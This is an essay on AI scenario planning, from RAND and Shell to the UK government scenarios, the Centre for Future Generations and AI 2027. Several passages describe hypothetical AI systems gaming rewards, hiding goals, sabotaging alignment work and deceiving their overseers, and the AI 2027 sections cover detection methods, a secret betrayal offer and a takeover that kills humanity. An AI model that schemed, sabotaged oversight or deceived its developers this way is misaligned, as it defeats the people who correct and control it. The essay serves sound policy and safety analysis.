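# Scenarios and Plans for Reaching Good Outcomes from Advanced AI

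## What these exercises are and where they came from

Scenarios and plans for advanced AI describe how the technology could develop over the coming years and what governments, companies and others might do about it. Forecasters, academics and policy groups write them to find out which decisions matter and to try out policies before anyone adopts them.

Many of these accounts look alike, usually because they are written as dated narratives, but their purposes differ greatly. An analyst who writes that the United States and China will probably sign a treaty limiting the training of the most powerful AI systems by 2035 has made a forecast, which is a statement of what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability. The analyst might instead write one story in which the two countries sign and another in which the talks collapse, so that a ministry can see how its strategy would fare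 in each. These are exploratory scenarios, which describe possible futures for testing decisions, and the analyst doesn't claim that either is likely or desirable. An analyst who thinks the two countries ought to sign, even if a treaty seems unlikely, might write out what would follow if they did. This is a prescriptive scenario, in which chosen actors follow a recommended course so that readers can see what the recommendation involves.

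The distinction is old in futures research. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts studies by what the user wants to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. A single study can mix these types, the paper adds. A prescriptive scenario belongs with the third question, though its author may start from a policy rather than a description of the target.

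Besides its goals, a plan specifies who acts, in what order and with what resources, and what they do when a step fails. In *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, Geurs and van Wee (2004) describe a Dutch study they worked on, whose goal was to cut carbon dioxide from transport by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2030. Replacing a country's whole stock of vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft takes at least 15 to 30 years by their estimate, so the deadline determines when the work has to start. They complained that most earlier studies of this kind had paid little attention to timing. In a 2022 essay on how the arrival of powerful AI could go well, Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues used war plans as a model for responding to failure. A war plan specifies in advance whom to inform and which units to activate, because it may be too late to work that out once the emergency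 starts.

### The AI terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Some authors prefer "transformative AI", which defines AI by the size of its effects, however its abilities compare with a person's. AI may become dangerous before it reaches superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that AI of merely human ability would be enormously influential if the world's hardware could run tens or hundreds of billions of copies, because machines would then do most of the world's thinking.

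Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. Developers train current systems partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and a system can learn to please the raters without learning what they wanted. The problem gets harder as systems become more capable. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, counts alignment as solved in its scenarios only if a method works where humans can no longer give accurate feedback. Aligning a system with its developer's aims also doesn't ensure that those aims are good.

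An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI, because each better system does better research. How fast this would happen is one of the main disagreements in the field, and much of what planners can ask of governments depends on it. The Centre for Future Generations counted research as automated once AI agents made the whole process at least three times faster. It also considered a far more abrupt case, in which a leading developer goes from automating half of its research to having superintelligence in less than a month. A legislature might keep up with a threefold speedup, but it could hardly pass a law in the more abrupt case.

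Compute is the hardware and processing needed to train and run AI systems. Authors often count hardware in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, and measure training runs in arithmetic operations. Compute matters to planners because inspectors can find and count it more easily than other parts of AI, such as ideas or code. Hobbhahn and colleagues pointed out that very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and that large computations use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, at least for now.

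### The outcomes to avoid

Most authors are trying to avoid the same few disasters. One is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Another is extreme concentration of power. Even if AI does exactly what it is told, a small group could use it to dominate everyone else. A third is war, which could grow out of the race to build the technology. The Centre for Future Generations lists a full-scale war between the United States and China among the dangers of an AI arms race, and considers AI that undermines nuclear deterrence, for instance by greatly improving missile defence. A government that expected its rival to develop such AI first might be tempted to strike early. A fourth, slower danger is mass impoverishment. If machines do most paid work and their owners keep the proceeds, people who live by their wages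 lose both income and bargaining power.

Guarding against one risk can make another worse. For example, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people who mainly fear extreme misuse of AI will tolerate more concentrated power, while those who fear that someone will permanently determine the future want power spread out, even if that brings some chaos.

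### From RAND to Shell

The word "scenario" came into strategy from Hollywood. In the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, wanted to know how a nuclear war might start, but they had almost no historical examples to study. According to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024), the screenwriter Leo Rosten, who also worked for RAND, took a slightly dated term for a film outline and applied it to his colleagues' projections.

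Herman Kahn made the method famous at RAND and then at the Hudson Institute, which he co-founded. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) defined a scenario as a fairly detailed account of a sequence of imagined events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. He valued scenarios partly as artificial case histories where real ones were scarce, and partly because writing one forces an analyst to deal with details that are easy to skip in abstract argument. He replied to critics who thought scenarios dangerously remote from reality that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device."

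That reply is fair, but if a story makes no prediction, events can't refute it, and readers must judge it by its plausibility. Kahn distrusted plausibility as a guide, and expected history to keep producing sequences of events that most observers would have dismissed beforehand. A single story is especially hard to judge. In the RAND paper *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, DeWeerd (1973) complained that defence analysts usually wrote scenarios for one crisis that the client had picked, which the reader could only accept or reject, and urged them to write a range of scenarios.

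Pierre Wack, an economist at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, applied Kahn's approach to business. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous precisely because they are often right. Planners assume that tomorrow will look much like today, so their forecasts fail during big shifts, when a company needs them most. In September 1972, his team showed Shell's top managers several possible futures, including an energy crisis following a disruption of the oil supply in 1975. The disruption came earlier, in the autumn of 1973.

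This is the method's most celebrated success, and Geurs and van Wee repeat the usual verdict that Shell coped better than many of its competitors. But Wack reported that in the months after the presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on them. He concluded that a good document was not enough and that planners had to change how managers saw the world.

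Shell's scenarios mostly explored what might happen to the company. John Robinson, who introduced the term "backcasting" in 1982 in work on energy policy, started from a future people wanted and worked backwards to the steps that would lead there. The practice is slightly older than the name. *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* (Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, 2006) traces it to energy studies that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s. The rationale is that deliberate choices can bring about a future that present trends make unlikely, and a forecaster who extrapolates those trends may never consider it. The paper also found a persistent weakness: the link between the distant vision and present policy is often weak.

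### Arrival in AI

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, thought most serious discussion of AI's future was too abstract. People argued about growth rates and the number of competing projects, but hardly anyone described what a particular year would be like. Kokotajlo (2021) tried to do this in *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued this way to 2026.

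In the story, chatbots are entertaining but erratic in 2022, and by 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and the hype is "insane". The hype fades in 2024, when many of the promised products still don't work well. China and the United States fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. By 2025 developers have shifted from building larger models to letting models run for longer before they answer, inside larger systems that he called bureaucracies, and AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026, along with a new chip shortage. Meanwhile, AI-run propaganda and censorship split the internet into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin.

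*What 2026 looks like* describes clumsy alignment failures. Developers reward a chatbot for long conversations, so it starts stalling to prolong them, and the developers change the reward. Researchers also set traps to see whether AI systems will behave treacherously. Some systems do, but nobody is much alarmed because other researchers can contrive situations in which the systems behave well.

The essay is a hybrid by the definitions above. Kokotajlo aimed for realism and said he knew of no similarly detailed story that was clearly more plausible, which puts it close to a forecast. But he gave no probability for the whole story, admitted leaving in things that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better, and fully expected real events to diverge from it quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* later judged that he had got most of it right, with some misses on dates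 and on propaganda. The essay's reputation helped prepare the ground for AI 2027, the longer scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025.

His story stopped before things had gone decisively well or badly. Most stories that did reach an outcome ended badly, and Karnofsky complained of "a big vacuum" where there should have been careful visions of a realistic best case. He thought AI companies, and perhaps key people in government, might quickly endorse such a vision, and that this would easily be worth billions of philanthropic dollars.

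Hobbhahn and colleagues quoted that passage and tried to fill some of the gap with six short success stories. In one, alignment turns out to be easy, and in another, the first powerful system is well aligned by luck. In the other four, many technical and legal safeguards work in combination, an AI-caused market crash leads to strict regulation, the United States and China agree to restrain development, or a state-led project gets far enough ahead to proceed cautiously. Hobbhahn and colleagues had little faith in these stories, explicitly calling three of the six unlikely and attaching heavy conditions to the rest.

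### Why success is harder to describe

Part of the difficulty is disagreement about the goal. Nearly every system of values condemns extinction and mass suffering, as *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes, but describing a good future requires value judgements on which people differ widely. The essay *Four visions of Transformative AI success* sorts the hopes of people working on the problem into four groups. The first group wants AI systems that help humans, and the second wants AI systems that act on their own. The third would rather enhance human brains. The fourth would not build transformative AI at all, an outcome the first two would consider a failure.

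A good path also seems to need many things to go right together. Wack had met this problem at Shell. In one of his 1972 scenarios, oil stayed plentiful and the company could carry on as before. His team called it the "three-miracles" scenario because explorers had to find enormous reserves everywhere, producing countries had to pump as much oil as their customers wanted, and supply had to continue without interruption from war or accident, since there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30 per cent in each oil region. If the regions were independent, the chance of success in three of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3 per cent.

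It is debatable how far this applies to AI. Any detailed story is improbable, including one of disaster, and the six sketches suggest there may be several separate routes to a good outcome. The steps along a route also aren't independent. For example, an agreement that slows development gives alignment researchers more time. Still, a success story has to account for every danger along the way, because one fatal failure is enough for disaster.

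Many hopeful authors avoid that work by starting after the danger has passed. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that such visions tend to lack a theory of transition, describing the outcome but skipping the years when AI is learning to do AI research, the institutions for cooperation are incomplete, and who will hold power is still undecided.

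## Building several futures from a few uncertainties

Planners who don't know how the transition to advanced AI will go can prepare for several versions of it. They pick the few factors that matter most, combine the possible outcomes of each into a handful of contrasting futures, and check how a proposed policy would fare in each future. Because these scenarios are exploratory, planners can start without agreeing on which future is most likely.

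### Choosing the uncertainties

The first step is to list everything that might shape the outcome. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) started from 27 factors, including market structure, how well people can interpret AI models, and the level of global conflict. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the outcome but whose values nobody knows. Important factors that seemed settled, such as continued improvement in the most advanced models over the next few years, formed the background of every scenario.

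The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors, chosen because a change in any of them could alter major decisions about investment, research or international agreements. It then dropped those that mainly worked through other factors, which left nine. For example, it dropped a global economic crisis because that would matter mostly by reducing funding for AI developers, and job losses because they would depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

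By contrast, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of the earlier set, treats labour displacement as a separate critical uncertainty to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. Both choices are defensible, because a think tank worried about arms races can treat unemployment as a consequence of other factors, while a finance ministry needs to consider it directly.

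Each uncertainty then needs a few possible states. The Centre for Future Generations used yes or no, with a threshold for each uncertainty. For example, powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, count as a yes if at least one took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train. The British update uses a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 are the extremes it treats as plausible for 2030. Even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

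### Counting the combinations

Planners can now list every combination of states and remove those that are internally inconsistent, a procedure known as morphological analysis. Six uncertainties that can each be low, medium or high give 3⁶, or 729, combinations, which is too many to read as separate stories.

Suppose the planners decide that low AI capability can't coexist with high labour displacement. The other four of the six uncertainties can each take any of three states, so this rules out 3⁴ = 81 combinations and leaves 648. Suppose they also decide that high security can't coexist with low global cooperation. That pair also appears in 81 combinations, but nine of them contain both forbidden pairs and were already ruled out, so the second decision removes 72 more and leaves 576.

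Planners can judge pairs of states instead of whole futures. Six uncertainties with three states each make 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of states, so planners make 135 judgements instead of 729.

Planners can easily mistake a tendency for a rule, though. If applied strictly, the second exclusion above would rule out one of the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios, in which security scores 4 out of 5 and cooperation gets the lowest possible score. Yet the office also says that secure AI requires internationally agreed standards, which would seem to justify the exclusion.

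For the earlier British set, officials used only the two extremes of each of their five uncertainties, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting. Those five are therefore not necessarily the most likely futures, and neither the British officials nor the Centre for Future Generations assigned probabilities to their scenarios.

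### The British scenarios

The six critical uncertainties of June 2026 are capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Distribution covers how many companies and countries compete at the frontier and how easily everyone else can use what they build. Security covers whether AI stays under human control and how much harm malicious people do with it. A high score can be bad news, since a 5 for labour displacement means AI is replacing large numbers of workers.

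| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and a fall in the market briefly reduces growth. AI writes nearly all code, but most organisations limit what it may do unsupervised. AI is no more capable in Open Frontier, but open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. This spreads the economic benefits and makes other countries less dependent on the United States. It also gives criminals and hostile states AI that can run hacking campaigns lasting weeks.

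Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most instructive scenarios to compare, because AI is equally capable in both and can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment is stable and real wages grow at a rate last seen in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, companies automate so quickly that only half of the people they replace find new jobs, and two American companies dominate the market. How workers fare therefore depends heavily on factors other than AI's ability, such as law, social expectations and the supply of compute.

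In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029. The leading system has acquired hidden goals during training and already controls critical infrastructure. Its operators dismiss the warnings because they are racing China. Take-Off is the only one of the five scenarios with the highest capability, and it also has the lowest security. So none of the five shows very powerful AI arriving and staying under control, which is the case people planning for a good outcome most need to examine.

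Officials had prepared the earlier scenarios quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, and published them in April 2025. Some revisions fixed combinations that didn't quite work. The old version of Transformation Economy, called AI Disrupts the Workforce, had a middling 3 for adoption. The Government Office for Science raised it to 5 because mass job losses require many firms to use AI. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn, since AI now seemed unlikely to disappoint outright. AI "Wild West" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1 because the scenario now represents a slowdown. Two scenarios about dangerous advanced AI merged into Take-Off, and officials added Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities.

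Both sets leave out any new action by the UK government. If a scenario already contained a new British regulator, officials couldn't use it to find out what the regulator would add. Other governments do act. In Take-Off, for instance, the leading American companies have joined a public-private partnership and China has nationalised its AI industry.

This design made all five of the earlier futures troubled ones. The Government Office for Science excluded largely benign futures because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require policy action. It admitted it was implausible that the British government would do nothing until 2030.

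The Office also had the research company Thinks discuss the earlier scenarios with 32 members of the public, in two workshops each. Participants ranked safety above capability and widespread use, saw job losses as inevitable, and held government and regulators responsible for safe AI and for protecting jobs. Their favourite scenario was AI Disappoints. Some didn't mind if companies wasted money on AI, as long as the other dangers didn't arise. The sample was small, and the scenarios' emphasis on problems probably influenced the answers, although participants had voiced more concern than excitement before seeing the scenarios.

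### Five scenarios with ten endings

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios. Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team narrowed these down by looking for pairs and triplets of factor values that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers.

Some of these exclusions are open to dispute. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an escalating arms race between the United States and China unless AI had automated AI research, because it doubted that governments would otherwise give AI such priority. That judgement removes 2⁷ = 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The British Open Frontier scenario comes fairly close to the excluded case, with hostile blocs, export controls and conflict in East Asia even though AI only speeds up research. The Centre also left out futures in which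 powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, which it thought quite possible but less relevant to policy.

The team grouped what remained into about ten storylines, drafted them year by year, and sent them to 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, excluding people with direct ties to industry. The first drafts assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some experts thought a long, wary standoff between rival powers was also plausible, so the final scenario has both endings.

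The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges its five scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many lead it. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each splits into two endings.

Plateau has two endings, which depend on the result of one enormous training run by a fictional company in 2027. In one, the run disappoints, investors pull out, and society gets time to adapt to AI that is useful but limited. The ending in which the run succeeds is worse. A rival soon releases an equally capable open-weight model, outsiders remove its safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms small companies and local governments.

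In the Diplomacy scenario, two AI incidents frighten governments into working together. The scenario ends either in an international licensing system, which makes AI safe but lets a few firms control the market, or in a pause that gradually weakens as the great powers lose trust in each other.

Take-off branches in a more troubling way. Its two endings share the same history until 2030. During that time, superintelligent systems come to run whole organisations and almost always appear helpful. In one ending they go on supporting human welfare, although people have lost much of their say. In the other, most of the advanced systems have been hiding goals of their own, and they take over. Which ending follows depends on whether alignment had worked years earlier, not on any choice made when the endings diverge, and the developers had no reliable way to check whether it had worked.

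The Centre then derived policies from the scenarios. *AI Preparedness*, by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, recommends 20 measures for Europe, grouped into building capacity, defending digital sovereignty and leading global governance. It assesses each one for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and robustness across the five scenarios. The measures include preparing national tax systems for a fall in paid work and researching how to make open-weight models harder to misuse.

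### Deciding what counts as success

A policy can only pass or fail if planners have said what they are trying to achieve. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, has tried to make these aims explicit. It builds scenarios from "strategic parameters", which are features of the world that largely determine the problem, such as how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard alignment proves to be. It then judges a strategy against threat models and theories of victory, which describe how a catastrophe could happen and how it could be avoided. Convergence Analysis also founded a network in which the Centre for Future Generations and others criticised one another's scenarios.

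A parameter that one government must treat as fixed may be one that another can change. A British official has to take American export controls on chips as given, but an official in Washington can change them. Parameters also interact, so planners who assess them one at a time can reach the wrong conclusions. A later arrival of advanced AI usually looks safer, but if alignment turned out to be easy, an earlier arrival might be better because AI could help with other dangers.

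Convergence Analysis also wants a theory of victory to be sustainable. A strategy that kept the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent a year could look successful in a scenario that stops in 2030. If the risk stayed at that level for a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

### Testing one policy

A policy is robust across scenarios if its results are acceptable in all or nearly all of them, even if other policies would do better in individual scenarios. The Government Office for Science provides a blank grid for testing this, with space to record what would help or hinder the policy in each future, whether people in 2030 would call it a success, who would gain or lose, and what to change now.

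The measures that Janků and colleagues recommend for immediate action include deploying AI-powered cyber defence across critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. The judgements below illustrate how this measure might fare in the British scenarios of 2026.

| Scenario | Conditions the policy would meet | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Attacks are common, but defence generally keeps pace | Works, with a modest benefit |
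| Open Frontier | Attackers generally outpace defenders | Valuable, if funding keeps up with the threat |
| Augmented Growth | Defensive AI stops most large attacks, but compute is scarce | Works, but competes with other services for compute |
| Transformation Economy | Two American companies supply the leading systems | Works, but makes the country more dependent on them |
| Take-Off | The leading AI secretly resists human control | Could backfire by giving that AI access to vital systems |

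The policy succeeds in four futures and could fail disastrously in the fifth. Nobody has said how likely each future is, so this doesn't mean the policy has an 80 per cent chance of success. But the possible failure is a reason to amend it. The government could restrict what the defensive AI may do without approval and make sure engineers can still run the grid by hand. The amended policy would be safer in Take-Off but slower to respond to attacks in Open Frontier, where speed matters most.

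### Surviving the future and choosing it

The amended policy might keep the hospitals running for longer in Take-Off, but it does nothing to change the leading AI's hidden goals or end the race that led people to ignore the warnings. The method's main limit is that it can find policies that hold up in many futures without showing how to reach a good one.

Testing policies against scenarios is limited by the way planners build the scenarios. They set factors such as international cooperation at the start, so a treaty is either present or absent before the test begins. A costly diplomatic campaign will look like a waste in every scenario with low cooperation, even though its purpose would be to make those scenarios less likely. Precautions therefore do better in the test than attempts to change the course of events. The Government Office for Science lists stronger international collaboration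 among its "low regret" measures, meaning those that help in most futures, but a ministry that agrees still has to work out how to bring it about.

Defenders of the method reply that scenarios are only its first half. Kyosovska and Crichton Miller (2026) describe a process in which planners build several futures, then use backcasting to find actions that would lead to desired outcomes within the constraints of each. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, used this process with 21 experts and stakeholders to study AI's effects on European innovation and jobs by 2045. The British officials also recommend backcasting. A department can write a new scenario it would prefer, or change the parts of existing ones that Britain can influence.

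The British reports explain how to do backcasting, but leave departments to choose the future and work out the steps that lead to it. This suggests that scenario planners do have goals, although the scenarios themselves don't show how to reach them.

Another, more practical defence is that many users of these scenarios have little power to choose the future. The Government Office for Science warned against overstating any single government's influence, and noted that Britain can only partly affect global factors such as AI capability and market structure. Coping with whatever arrives is a reasonable aim for a country in that position. It is much less adequate for the United States, China or a leading AI company, whose decisions will strongly influence which future the others have to cope with.

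## Writing one future forward, step by step

A writer who works forward starts from the present, asks what would probably happen next, writes it down as if it had happened, and asks again. The story can include a treaty only when one government has a reason to offer it and another has a reason to sign. Planners who instead build several futures from a few uncertainties decide in advance whether the great powers will cooperate in each one.

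*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used this method to tell a story that runs from mid-2025 to 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo had written *What 2026 looks like* the same way, but alone. For *AI 2027*, he worked with three other researchers and Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The scenario was the first major release from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo directs.

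### Asking what happens next

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Because they aimed for predictive accuracy, *AI 2027* is closer to a forecast than to the exploratory scenarios that governments use.

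Even so, a good forward scenario can't simply string together the most likely event at each step. Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario, explained why in *50* (2026), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP. If there is a 3 per cent chance each month of something extraordinary, the best guess for any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens. But the chance of going three years without an extraordinary event is only 0.97³⁶, or about 33 per cent, so a writer who always picks the best guess ends up with a future that is too normal. Lifland thought the team had probably still included too few strange events.

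The team tried to choose the most likely answers to the big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far the government would step in. They accepted that most of the details would be wrong. Lifland recalled giving the specific goals of their fictional AI perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right.

A writer also has to make sure that actors don't behave conveniently just to keep the plot moving. The AI Futures Project's October 2025 essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests asking, "Is the world in equilibrium?" It is if every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If an actor has passed up an obvious move, the writer must either let it make the move or explain why it doesn't.

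In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies think they may be able to steal an American model only once, because the company will tighten its security afterwards. They have to choose between taking a weaker model now and waiting for a better one that they may not be able to steal. The company tells the White House about its most dangerous model because the executive branch might find out anyway and is the only body that could stop the company.

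One reader of the essay objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act from ego or whim. The test can allow for that, since ignorance or vanity could explain a missed move. But the writer then has to predict a particular person's temperament, which is much harder than working out what a company or country would gain.

### The road to October 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain makes its models especially good at AI research so that each one helps build the next. A progress multiplier measures how much they help. A multiplier of 3 means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding compute, which continues at its normal pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only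 about five times faster.

| Date | OpenBrain's leading system | Multiplier | What else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | China starts merging its companies' AI research into one national effort |
| Early 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | China steals the model, and American cyberattacks in reply do little damage |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Agent-3 codes better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies |
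| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Washington plans for strikes on Chinese data centres and rebuffs Chinese overtures on arms control |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company |

Agent-4 goes wrong because its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. As a result, it comes to care about succeeding and treats its other rules as annoying constraints. Its job includes designing Agent-5, which it secretly plans to make loyal to itself. It doesn't try to escape from the data centre, because it expects to gain more by staying and being trusted.

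The evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. Adding random noise to copies of it improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover when they are irrelevant to its work.

### The forecasts behind the story

Five research supplements on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security accompany the story. The team worked on the story and the supplements in parallel, often using the models to check the story.

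The team made the compute forecast early and used its numbers directly in the story. For the forecast of AI goals, the team listed hypotheses and chose the one that seemed most likely. The security forecast mostly confirmed that the theft of Agent-2 was plausible. The timelines and takeoff forecasts, which cover when AI automates coding and how quickly it improves after that, came later. In an interview with AXRP, Lifland described these two mainly as explanations of the team's reasoning, because moving the plot by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast did help to space out the milestones.

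*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In early 2025 a leading model could do 15-minute tasks with 80 per cent reliability. Jurkovic's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would have to manage tasks of a month and a half, or about 250 working hours. That is 1,000 times longer, or about ten doublings.

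If each doubling takes 4.5 months, as they estimate, ten doublings take 45 months and finish in late 2028. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, which Jurkovic gave a 40 per cent chance, the ten take about 29 months and finish in August 2027. A judgement about whether doublings get faster can therefore move the date by more than a year, though the full model also adjusts for cost, speed and AI's own help with research.

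After considering other factors too, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters had a combined median of 2033. The story's date of March 2027 is earlier than all of these. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because the estimates include a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did. However, the team estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the story.

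To forecast takeoff, the team estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortened that time to account for AI's help. By this estimate, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence that December. They thought progress over that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

### One vote and two endings

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo about Agent-4. Amid public outrage, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

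In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the government's trust and eventually runs much of the economy and the military. China offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, but the President sees no reason to stop while America is winning. The two countries' AIs later negotiate a peace deal that serves only the AIs, and in 2030 a successor they designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

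In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, so two members changing sides determines whether humanity survives. The team thought the race ending more likely and wrote it first. They then returned to the same branch point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The slowdown ending is therefore a forecast conditional on success, and it became an early, unusually detailed account of how a good outcome might come about.

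### How the slowdown succeeds

OpenBrain first disconnects the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, which forces them to write to one another in English. It then brings in dozens of outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies about Agent-4's earlier work. The copies can't coordinate their lies, so they contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after the researchers discover that it has been hiding what it learned about the inner workings of AI, which it planned to use to control its successor.

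The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English. Agent-3 and Agent-4 had passed long lists of numbers back into themselves, a format that people couldn't read but that could hold more than 1,000 times as much information as a written word or word fragment. Without this format, Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by then. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers can now see it plotting. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander hoped that anyone considering unreadable reasoning in real life would remember that the decision to use it doomed humanity in the story.

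By December OpenBrain has lost its lead because of the slowdown. But the President has merged the leading American AI projects and given OpenBrain most of their compute, raising its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. The extra compute lets it recover while being more careful than DeepCent. Researchers try many training methods on Safer-1, read its reasoning to see which goals each method produces, and use what they learn to train Safer-2, which is aligned. Safer-2 then oversees the more capable Safer-3, whose reasoning humans can't fully follow, and Safer-3 designs the superintelligent Safer-4.

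DeepCent doesn't have time to do any of this, and its AI remains misaligned. In July 2028 that AI secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the offer to the White House, while the Chinese leadership hears only about an attractive peace treaty. To enforce the treaty, the two AIs design a third, along with chips that can run only that AI, and both countries begin replacing their hardware. Once enough of the chips are in place, a government that broke the treaty would face resistance from the AI running on its own infrastructure.

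War recedes, diseases become curable and poverty disappears. Around 2030 the AIs help bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup, and a world government forms under American control.

### Why its authors did not recommend it

Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed the vote to slow down but little of what follows it. They said the ending made optimistic technical assumptions and showed how humanity might muddle through with luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles." In that ending, OpenBrain has only a few months to solve alignment. By the time it builds Safer-4, AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe, and the human researchers know they will not get a second attempt.

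The team tried to write a slowdown scenario that would still end well if alignment took longer than two or three months. Lifland said they couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because international politics kept getting in the way. They may have failed partly for lack of imagination, but the difficulty also points to a weakness in any plan to pause briefly late in AI development, since the alignment research has to be finished before rivals catch up.

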